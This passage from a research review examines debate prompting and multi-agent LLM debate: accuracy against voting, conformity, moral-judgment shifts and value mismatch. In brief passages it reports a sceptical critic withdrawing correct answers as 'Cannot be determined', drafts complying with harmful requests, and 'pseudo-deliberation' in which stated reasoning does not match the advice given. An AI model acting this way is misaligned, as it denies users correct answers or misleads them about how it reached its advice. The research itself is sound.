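Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. People had far more errors to correct than most of the models, which may explain part of their larger gain. But Gemma also had many, and the debates made it worse. These judges were all weaker than the debaters, at least on standard benchmarks, so the results don't show how well Opus 4.5 would judge a debate it wrote.

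In another condition, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. People's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives a user who makes the final decision a reason to read the whole transcript instead of just a verdict and the arguments for it.

When several people judge the same debate, they may be able to decide by vote without discussing it first. Majority votes among small groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

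### When no side should win

The invented invoice prompt requires a verdict of either "report now" or "stay silent unless asked". A sensible bookkeeper might ask the owner first, or wait a day to check the contract, but the model can't choose to do either without breaking the prompt's instructions.

In a preliminary test by Radharapu and colleagues, GPT-4o usually picked one of the two positions when the prompt didn't mention neutrality, and models were more likely to stay neutral when the prompt offered it as a choice. For the invoice, the user could therefore add "ask the owner" and "wait until tomorrow and check the contract" to the list of verdicts.

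The decision rule can still work against these options. If "ask the owner" is everyone's second choice, it gets no votes when each character votes only for its favourite. A ranked vote or a compromise rule gives it a better chance. Kaesberg and colleagues found something similar on a reading test in which some questions had no answer in the text. Voting scored higher overall, but consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, and stricter consensus rules did even better.

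Some decisions can be split among the options. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who divide their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. A debate about a budget could end in a similar split, but a debate about whether the firm should report an error has to end in a yes or no.

Every day of delay gives Walter the silence he wants, so if the model decides to wait, it should set a deadline and state what the firm will find out by then. The owner also gains from silence, so Ines could reasonably object if the model left the decision to the owner alone. The firm's outside accountant might be a fairer choice.

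A user also has to decide when to refer a case to a person. Stated confidence is a useful guide when the judge is human. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of people's judgments after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence is less reliable, so when the judge is a model, it is better to run the debate several times and refer the case to a person if the verdict keeps changing.

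## Evidence on questions with a known answer

When a question has an answer key, researchers can count how often a debate ends in the right answer. Most have run these debates through separate calls to several copies of a model or to different models. Solo Performance Prompting and Town Hall Debate Prompting are closer to debate prompting because one model writes all the parts. However, their characters are mostly experts who share a goal, and both studies used models that are now out of date.

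### One model writing all the parts

Wang and colleagues tested Solo Performance Prompting with GPT-4 on three tasks. In the first, the model wrote a story that had to include the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions, and its score was the share of answers that appeared in the text. The second was a version of Codenames in which the model gave a clue and then guessed the words from it. The third was a set of 200 logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The scores below are percentages, averaged over two runs.

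| Method | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Criticising and rewriting its own draft | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The paper reports relative gains, so its 18.5% improvement on logic puzzles is a rise of 10.6 percentage points over direct questioning. Solo Performance Prompting beat chain-of-thought by only 2.5 points, or about five puzzles out of 200, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

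The trivia results are more convincing, but they may not be due to the exchange between characters. Before the story begins, the characters state relevant facts. In one example, a fan of the singer Jay Chou names the last song on his second album. With direct questioning, the model started the story immediately, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked it for a plan or a series of steps. A prompt that told GPT-4 to answer the trivia questions first and then write the story might have done just as well, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

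Criticising and rewriting a draft took three times as many calls as Solo Performance Prompting but hardly changed the trivia scores, so extra calls alone did not produce the gain. The choice of characters also seemed to matter, since a fixed pair called "AI Assistant" and "Expert" scored lower on every task than experts chosen for the question. Some of that drop may come from replies that ended before giving a final answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gained nothing from the method. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped, as if it were the user's turn.

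Sandwar and colleagues tested Town Hall Debate Prompting on 200 logic puzzles about houses. The model had to fill in a grid with one cell for each fact about each house. Five characters debated for three rounds and voted. They compared this with a chain-of-thought prompt that had one worked example. All figures are percentages, with the debate first and chain-of-thought second.

| Model | Whole puzzles solved | Cells correct | Blank outputs |
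|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0 / 28.9 | 54.8 / 53.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24 / 22.3 | 49.0 / 36.0 | 0.8 / 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 / 18.5 | 42.0 / 41.7 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

The headline figure is GPT-4o's 13-point rise in correct cells. But GPT-4o produced a blank output for 22.3% of the puzzles with chain-of-thought and for only 0.8% with debate. If blanks score zero, its accuracy on the puzzles it answered was

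- with chain-of-thought, 36.0 / (1 − 0.223) ≈ 46%
- with debate, 49.0 / (1 − 0.008) ≈ 49%

Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more often. By the same calculation, the share of answered puzzles that GPT-4o solved completely fell from about 29% to 24%. This comparison is unfair to debate if the blanks were mostly on the hardest puzzles. Fewer blanks are useful in themselves, but the debate prompt required a set output format, and that instruction alone might have prevented many of the blanks.

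Claude's result is the best evidence for the method. If one treats its two scores as independent samples of 200 puzzles, the standard error of the difference, which measures typical chance variation, is

√(0.370 × 0.630 / 200 + 0.289 × 0.711 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The gap of 8.1 points is about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of two. The baseline is also odd, because 28.9% of 200 puzzles is not a whole number. It may be an average over several runs or come from a different set of puzzles.

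Claude's totals don't fit its separate scores for easy and hard puzzles either. A total is a weighted average of those two scores, and both of GPT-4o-mini's totals imply that about 22% of the puzzles were easy. With that share, Claude's debate scores of 86.4% on easy puzzles and 15.4% on hard ones would give a total of 31%, and its chain-of-thought scores of 84.1% and 10.9% would give 27%, making the gain 4 points instead of 8.

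Sandwar and colleagues chose five characters after more than 30 runs with casts of 2 to 15. Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to exaggerate a benefit. On a multiple-choice version of the puzzles, seven characters did best. GPT-4o's accuracy on that version rose by 4 points, while the share of questions it left blank fell from 8% to zero.

The worked examples in the prompts contain very little disagreement. In the multiple-choice example, all three experts approve an arrangement that puts the bird in the house with the yellow roof, although a clue puts the bird's owner next door to that house. A model that follows this pattern will confirm answers instead of checking them. GPT-4o-mini often did something similar, repeating wrong ideas with little correction.

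Neither study compared debate prompting with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of thought. Five characters who each speak in three rounds produce fifteen speeches, and self-consistency might have been as accurate with the same total length of text.

### An early success for multi-agent debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* reported larger gains from debates among three copies of ChatGPT. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and a debate 81.8%. On grade-school math problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate also raised accuracy on an academic multiple-choice test from 63.9% to 71.1%, and to 74.2% when the copies played a professor, a doctor and a mathematician.

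In some of these debates, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. Letting copies read one another's reasoning therefore has an advantage over a majority vote, which can only choose among the answers already given. But each copy in the debate answered again after every exchange, so the debate used more responses than a vote over three answers. In Huang and colleagues' later experiment, a vote over nine responses beat a debate that also used nine.

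### Comparisons at equal cost

A better prompt can sometimes improve accuracy more than a debate does. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Solo Performance Prompting, gave GPT-3.5 three reasoning tests. A single copy averaged 67.4%, and a debate between three copies averaged 71.7%. With a worked example in the prompt, the single copy averaged 75.6% and the debate 73.9%. The example raised the single copy's score by about 8 points, nearly twice the gain from debate without the example. This is a further reason for caution about Solo Performance Prompting, because its prompt contains two worked examples and the direct prompt it was compared with had none.

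In the same experiments, discussion sometimes led to a wrong answer on a question that a single copy of the model got right. In some cases, a judge picked the wrong side. More often, a copy that began with the right answer gave it up after reading the other copies' responses.

Many early papers compared debate only with direct questioning, which is easy to beat. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) evaluated five debate methods on four models and nine tests, using about six model calls per debate. With GPT-4o-mini, the debates beat direct questioning in 34 of 45 comparisons. But no method significantly outperformed chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the result. Three of the five methods corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, while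 the other two did less of both.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debating from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a model answered each question alone, and the researchers took a majority vote. The copies then debated and voted again. The table also shows results from Ferreira and colleagues, who compared three-round debates between three copies with votes over nine independent samples.

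| Study | One copy | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, seven tests | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, four tests | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

In the first two rows, the vote scores higher than the debate. It also takes less computation, because it uses only the debate's opening answers. The arithmetic results are the opposite of the early ChatGPT results. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 99% of the problems right by vote, but 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five.

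Ferreira and colleagues used small models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on these tests for a debate to correct. In ten teams that they ran for different numbers of rounds, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat. This study also had blank outputs, which counted as wrong. Some copies returned them in long debates because the transcript filled the space available for a model's input and output. In one matched comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed this problem and by 0.06 points afterwards.

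Giving the copies characters lowered the average score from 84.4% to 81.9%. These characters had unusual styles of thinking, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", and no assigned values. Teams of three nearly identical characters did even worse, scoring 4 to 7 points below debates without characters on three of the tests. This suggests that the lower scores weren't caused by characters failing to understand one another. Ferreira and colleagues think that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question. Stronger models lost less, and the largest model's character debates beat a matched vote on two tests.

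In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) collected results from nine studies of multi-agent systems. The system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it had no advantage over a vote over several samples. Across the studies that compared systems with sampling or with an equal budget, the systems scored about 4 points lower on average. This isn't independent confirmation, because the nine studies include those of Zhang and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Tran and Kiela, and six of the nine set out to check earlier claims for such systems. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar finding from tests that equalised calls, tokens and money.

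Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1%, using 13,982 tokens per question. With so few questions, the true difference could be a few points in either direction. In a placebo version of the debate, messages from debates about different questions replaced those from the other copies. Accuracy was 55.0%, about four questions fewer than in the real debate, so most of the debate's accuracy evidently didn't depend on what the other copies said about the question.

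### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain the strength of voting with a mathematical model. Each copy divides a certain amount of belief among the possible answers. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that answer. It then reads the answers of all the copies and, for each one, adds one unit to its belief in that answer.

Suppose five copies each start with 10 units of belief, 6 of them on the right answer. Each copy then has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five answers are right. Each answer a copy reads adds one unit, so it ends up with 15 units, of which an average of 6 + 3 = 9 are on the right answer. Its expected belief in the right answer is 9/15, which is still 60%. That belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers are right, and falls to 6/15, or 40%, if all five are wrong. Over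 many debates these changes cancel out. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

A vote does better because it combines independent answers. With five copies that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right in about 68.3% of cases. If the copies debate for one round before voting, the same model gives about 67.5%. Each copy is as likely to be right as before, but they now tend to make the same mistakes because they have all read the same answers.

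The theorem assumes that the copies only count answers, so it doesn't prove that arguing is useless. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a model on self-debate, and it did benefit from an exchange once it had learned to judge conflicting solutions.

Models sometimes behave as if they were only counting one another's answers, and sometimes they don't even follow the majority. Zhang and colleagues print a debate in which three copies of a model must name the feeling of someone having fun. Two choose "pleasure" and one chooses "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switch, so "laughter" becomes the majority answer although none of them had found an error.

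Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the theorem predicts. Ferreira and colleagues' results fit the theorem less well. Copies changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the debates corrected more errors than they introduced. Debate still did no better than a vote over nine samples. One likely reason is that many of the corrected errors were occasional slips, which the other samples would have outvoted anyway.

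When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies of the model from abandoning right answers, accuracy after five rounds reached about 83%, compared with 71% for an ordinary debate of that length. Users have no answer key, so the researchers also tried letting a copy keep its answer whenever it matched the majority. This raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly less than the 76.9% from a vote with no debate.

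### Agreement on the wrong answer

Similar models tend to agree more as they debate, whether or not they are right. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical analysis showing that debates often converge on the majority opinion even when it is a common misconception. If most copies of a model start with the same mistake, each one reads several confident statements of that mistake and few or no statements of the correct answer.

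In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five independent answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4% of the multiple-choice questions. After a debate, that share rose to 16.4%. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled far more often after the debate.

In another experiment, five copies had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six that favoured the right one, so the group could succeed only by sharing information. Most copies began with the wrong candidate. When such a copy's four partners also named that candidate, it changed its mind only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% with placebo messages.

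The debates picked the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Votes without a debate were right in only 7.7%. A single copy that could read all the criteria was right in 92.5%, so the model could easily solve the problem. In the debates, the copies rarely shared all their information.

### Debates between different models

Debate may correct more mistakes when the models differ, because different models make different mistakes. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation, argues that many debates fail because they use similar models and encourage them to cooperate. It compares model debates with human groups, noting that about 90% of people fail a well-known logic task alone, while small groups solve it 70% to 80% of the time if at least one member has the right insight. Pecher reports that a sufficiently diverse set of models can also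 do much better by debating.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by letting GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B take turns at random within a debate. The simplest debate method then averaged 76.7% over nine tests, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for debates that used only one model. The mixed debates also beat the two models' average chain-of-thought score of 72.5%. However, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with chain-of-thought, so using the better model without a debate would have worked about as well.

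Voting can also benefit from differences between models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. The debates scored 1.04 points lower on average. Mixed teams often beat their best member, and by a larger margin when they voted than when they debated. The benefit seems to come mainly from combining the models' answers, and less from having them argue.

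*CRAwDAD* (2025) gives more support to debate. In it, two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, debated questions about cause and effect. When they disagreed at first, the debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. DeepSeek-R1 started with lower scores, conceded more often and gained more. The result needs some caution because Qwen3's answers tended to look more persuasive to a non-expert when they were wrong. A weaker model will also usually improve by deferring to a stronger one, even if it can't judge the argument.

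### Debating only some questions

Disagreement is a natural signal for starting a debate. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and a debate could correct it. If they agree, a debate uses more compute and may change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Fan and colleagues used a similar idea in iMAD, which has a single model briefly debate itself and looks for signs of doubt in that debate. If a full debate follows, one debater starts by defending the original answer but may later switch to its opponent's answer or a third one.

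An invented example shows how much a model could gain by debating only the questions it seems unsure about. The strong model described earlier drops from 90 right answers in 100 to 84 if it debates every question, because debate corrects 30% of its wrong answers and overturns 10% of its right ones. Suppose it seems unsure about 20 of the questions and got 13 of those right. At the same rates, debating only those 20 would correct 2.1 answers and spoil 1.3 on average, for a total of 90.8. Selection avoids the 6-point loss but adds less than 1 point to the original score.

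Finding the questions on which debate will help is harder. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested a rule that uses three independent answers to decide whether to start a debate. The rule identified questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful. On average, debate did only slightly better than voting because its successes and failures largely cancelled out. The paper also describes an earlier method that debates only low-confidence questions and handles most of the others with less computation.

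This approach works just as well with debate prompting. A user can ask a factual question directly three times and request a debate only if the answers differ. This saves effort but won't catch a misconception that appears in all three answers.

### What applies to a single transcript

Voting loses most of its benefit when one model writes all the characters in a single transcript, because their answers aren't independent. Five characters who agree may provide little more evidence than one. To get that benefit, a user has to run the whole debate several times and count the verdicts.

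Choi and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly either, since it describes copies that answer separately, but its lesson about counting still holds. If a model settles a factual question by choosing the answer most of its characters support, it relies on a count of characters that the prompt's writer set arbitrarily. The characters' arguments can help only if the model judges them on their merits.

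Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy:

- The agents have different information.
- An outside check, such as running a piece of code, can tell right answers from wrong ones.
- The agents are different models that make different mistakes.

Debate prompting meets none of these conditions unless the user adds an outside check, so any gain has to come from making better use of the facts the model already has. The candidate experiment is a reason to give every character all of those facts. If only Ines knew about the contract and only Walter knew about the firm's cash, the debate might never combine the two facts.

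Sandwar and colleagues warn that a long debate can also hit an output limit before the model reaches a verdict. Testers should therefore report blank outputs separately from wrong answers.

The placebo test would also be easy to adapt to debates about factual questions. After the debate, a tester could replace one character's speeches with equally long ones from an unrelated debate, then ask a fresh copy of the model for the answer. If accuracy hardly falls over many questions, that character's arguments contributed little.

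## Evidence on choices between values

There is no answer key for whether Ines or Walter should prevail, so researchers can't score the decision as they would an answer to a logic puzzle. The other ways of assessing it each have a weakness.

| Measure | What a tester compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human judgments | The model's verdicts with those of a group of people | The group may be wrong or evenly split |
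| Stability | Verdicts on differently worded versions of one case | A model can be consistently careless |
| Range of considerations | The number of relevant points or values in each text | A model can mention a point without weighing it |
| Match between endorsed and enacted values | The values a model says matter with those its decision serves | The model may have good reasons to change its mind |
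| Later approval | The views of the people affected, once they know the outcome | Luck affects outcomes, and some of those people may go unheard |

A debate can improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose a tester words the invoice case in five ways. When asked directly, the model recommends reporting the error every time and mentions two considerations, honesty and the probable debt. With a debate, it also mentions wages, the clerk's job and the timing of the payment, which raises the range of considerations from two to five. But it now recommends silence in two of the five versions. Stability, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen versions get the same verdict, falls from 100% to 40%, because only 4 of the 10 possible pairs match.

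Agreement scores depend on which judgments the tester uses. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made decisions about 100 dilemmas without a debate. They matched people's quick, intuitive votes 62% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but matched a vote on what was best for the person described in the dilemma only 28% to 48% of the time. In 64 of the dilemmas, that person was behaving badly, and helping them wasn't the ethical choice.

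Majority opinion can also hide how divided people are. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, larger models broadly share people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but hold them much more strongly. The survey also mentions a 2022 study in which chain-of-thought predicted people's judgments about rule-breaking better than an ordinary prompt did. A debate should therefore have to beat chain-of-thought at predicting people's judgments too.

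On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, Li and colleagues found that human debaters concentrated on concern for everyone and care for those close to them, while an AI debating system also brought in pleasure, conformity, achievement, security, autonomy and novelty. They point out that this breadth may reflect either an inclusive argument or an unfocused one. No decision followed these debates, so they don't show whether the extra values would have affected one.

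None of the studies below measured later approval.

### Three models judge everyday disputes

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* first appeared in October 2025 as *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*. In it, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Different models debated one another, so no model played several roles. All three models are now out of date, and none is a reasoning model.

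The researchers chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. For each post, a model could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information. In the parallel format, two models gave their first verdicts independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

| Debate | Agreed at once | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
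|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. Gemini usually gave way, but that doesn't mean GPT had better arguments, because a model that rarely changes its verdict can get the same result without them.

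In the sequential format, the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own. GPT now behaved very differently. When Claude went first, its debates with GPT ended in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when GPT went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies with a statistical model:

log-odds of a verdict = starting preference + inertia + conformity × number of matching verdicts

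The starting preference depends on the model and the dilemma. Inertia applies if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. Conformity has separate values for verdicts from earlier rounds and verdicts from the current round. The table shows the factor by which each tendency multiplied the odds of a verdict.

| Model | Having given the verdict in the last round | Reading it once earlier in the current round |
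|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

If GPT had a 20% chance of choosing a verdict, for example, reading that verdict from another model would raise the chance to about 70%. In a separate test, reading a verdict roughly halved DeepSeek-V3.2's odds of giving the same one.

Characters in a debate prompt always speak in turn, so if the model responds to them as GPT responded to other models, whoever opens the debate could have a large advantage. Swapping Ines and Walter changes both who opens and who closes, so a user can't tell which matters. Giving the opening speaker one extra speech at the end would help separate the two effects, since the same character would then open and close.

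The prospect of a debate can also change a verdict before anyone has argued. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had each model judge all the dilemmas alone, three times. Gemini judged the writer not to blame in 26% to 27% of cases alone, but in 51% to 52% of its opening verdicts in debates. Its three solo runs gave almost identical totals, so chance doesn't explain the difference. GPT's and Claude's verdicts changed much less.

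### Which values moved

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini emphasized empathy and constructive dialogue more. When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict after debating GPT, it often adopted GPT's values of personal liberty. GPT most often adopted empathy.

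Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across the two. The overlap rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, but by only 6% to 17% when the models never agreed.

This could mean that the models persuaded each other about what matters. But a model that adopts another's verdict may also copy the reasons given for it, so the same pattern could be rationalisation. The labels are also rough, as a human's labels for 100 explanations had an average overlap of 0.53 with Gemini's, equivalent to sharing between three and four values out of five.

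Prompting the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent reduced the number of changed verdicts and raised the share of debates without agreement in all three pairings, for example from 9.4% to 18.4% for Claude and GPT. When the prompt gave reaching consensus the same priority as finding the correct verdict, all three models changed their verdicts more often. According to the paper, agreement did not increase, but its figures show that the share of debates without agreement fell in two of the three pairings and rose slightly for Claude and Gemini.

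### Copies that accept more harm together

A debate can also push decisions in a consistent direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using dilemmas about harming someone to produce a greater total benefit. A utilitarian judgment favours the option with the greatest total benefit, even if it breaks an ordinary moral rule.

The study used six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3. In the solo condition, one copy of a model rated how acceptable the harmful action was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgment, and then each rated the action privately. The copies ran separately and had no assigned values, so this was multi-agent debate.

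Groups gave higher ratings in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a copy working alone had a 50% chance of giving at least a 5, a copy in a group would have a 64% chance. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. In "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm comes from something like flipping a switch, discussion had no significant effect.

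The shift appeared in all six models, although GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. Estimated separately for each model, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1 to 5.2 for Gemma 3. The reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 also shifted, with multipliers of 2.0 and 3.4.

Human groups also become more utilitarian. Psychologists have proposed that groups may give more weight to consequences, give less weight to moral rules, or be less reluctant to act. Keshmirian and colleagues tested all three explanations and found support only for the first. They used a questionnaire that varies whether the beneficial option breaks a rule and whether it requires action, and a scale that distinguishes equal concern for everyone from a willingness to harm people directly.

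Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the cause of the shift differs between models. GPT-4.1, for instance, seemed more willing in a group to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences. But any explanation is much less well established than the shift itself, and the signs of their estimates are hard to reconcile. They describe both +0.427 for GPT-4.1 and −0.868 for Llama 3.3 as shifts towards utilitarian choices. They also report that groups showed more equal concern for everyone overall, although the estimates for five of the six models are negative.

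The comparison also lacks a control in which a single copy reconsiders its rating for six rounds, which would show how much of the shift came from extra writing and how much from the other copies. The study doesn't show that groups decide better or worse, because people who disagree about utilitarianism will disagree about whether the shift is an improvement. For debate prompting, the practical risk is that a verdict moves towards accepting harm although none of the characters' values called for it. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting voices as a possible remedy, but they didn't test this. In a staged debate, a dissenting voice could be a character who objects to harming people on principle.

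### When a model's advice doesn't match its values

A model can say that a value matters and then give advice that neglects it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, measured this gap with VALDI, a set of 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. One model answered in a single voice, so the test involved no debate. It had three tasks:

1. For each situation, the model said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values.
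2. It answered the person at once.
3. It wrote four steps of reasoning and then answered the person.

Other models identified the values in each answer and whether the answer encouraged or discouraged them. The researchers then compared these labels with the model's own statements, using a score that would be 1 for a perfect match. Random labels scored about 0.3. The results for a sample of 500 situations were:

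| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning reduced the match in three of the four models. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, the newest. The problem may be less common in newer models, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

The losses were also small. On the full set, Rakshit and colleagues measured the distance between GPT-4o's stated values V and the values A in its answers as

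distance = (1 / 20) × Σ |Vₖ − Aₖ|

Each of the ten values scores +1 if the model encourages it, 0 if the model is neutral and −1 if the model discourages it. The distance rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785 when GPT-4o reasoned first. Multiplying that 0.01 increase by 20 gives 0.2 steps per situation, or one additional step of disagreement in every five situations.

GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its answer. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", because the reasoning looks principled but the advice doesn't follow it. Leaving out a value could also result from good deliberation. If Walter wants to protect the firm's $4,000 and then learns that it is a debt, the verdict should differ from his first position. The VALDI score compares the answer with the model's first statement of its values, so a justified change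 of mind counts as a failure.

### Checking the answer or the reasoning

Rakshit and colleagues also built a repair system, VIVALDI. One component compares the values in a text with those the model endorsed, another plans changes, and a third rewrites the text. VIVALDI differs from debate prompting because several models shared these jobs and its components don't argue for opposing options.

The table shows results for GPT-4o after one and two rounds of rewriting. People also compared answers from 60 of the situations without knowing which method had produced them. The reported preferences exclude ties.

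| Text the system repaired | Match with stated values | People who preferred the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| None, answering at once | 0.451 | |
| None, reasoning first | 0.432 | |
| The reasoning | 0.431, then 0.444 | 56.7%, then 60.0% |
| The final answer | 0.539, then 0.577 | 68.0%, then 65.2% |
| The reasoning and, if needed, the final answer | 0.533, then 0.521 | 72.4%, then 71.4% |

Repairing the answer improved the score considerably, but repairing the reasoning hardly helped. Part of the gain was almost guaranteed, because the system found mismatches with the same method the researchers used to score the result. The human preferences are more independent evidence. But people compared repaired answers with immediate answers, and compared the results of the other two kinds of repair with answers that followed reasoning, so the percentages don't show which repair was best.

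A user of debate prompting could apply the same idea by checking the debate and then the verdict. Suppose Ines and Walter agree to tell the supplier today, but the model's final instruction is to wait until the end of the month. Improving their speeches wouldn't fix that. The user could ask a fresh copy of the model to list what the characters agreed on and compare the instruction with each item.

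### One model as author and critic

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, had one model play two roles in a single output. The model first analysed a request and drafted an answer as a "Helpful Assistant", then wrote a critique and a final answer as a "Critical Evaluator". The critic used ideas from ethics, law or psychology, or just reflected on the draft. The assistant never replied to the critic, so the two didn't debate.

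The six models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Llama 4, are now outdated. Two of the three tests had answer keys, and the third checked whether models refused harmful requests, so none involved choices between values. The results still show how a built-in critic can affect a draft.

The psychological critic, which was instructed to be sceptical, raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 67.1% to 73.2%, but lowered it from 90.0% to 83.9% on questions designed to reveal social bias. On the bias questions, the critic changed 126 right answers to wrong ones, 122 of them to "Cannot be determined". In one example, a passage described one neighbour as unemployed and the other as an engineer at a technology company. The model correctly inferred which was more likely to work as a developer, but then withdrew the answer because not every engineer is a developer.

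A sceptical character could have the same effect on a value choice. If Ines treats any uncertainty as a reason not to decide, the model may choose "wait until tomorrow" even when the facts are clear enough to act, so a cautious verdict isn't automatically a better one.

When DeepSeek-V3 followed the two-role format with an ethical critic, 73.1% of its drafts complied with harmful requests, compared with 9.1% of its final answers. With simple reflection, compliance fell only from 31.7% to 25.5%. Much of the difference between these drops comes from the drafts, which complied far more often with the ethical critic. Li-Chen and colleagues used a different prompt for each critic, and the model may have written a more compliant draft because it expected a strict critic to correct it. Comparing only final answers avoids this problem, and compliance was about 16 percentage points lower with the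 ethical critic.

### What a debate does for its reader

A debate may benefit its reader even if it doesn't improve the model's decision. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, studied whether simulated debates reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust information that supports one's existing beliefs. A language model created characters with different perspectives and voiced all of them, apparently through separate prompts. For example, a space scientist might argue with an environmentalist about whether people should colonise space. Users could edit the cast, request more rounds and bookmark arguments.

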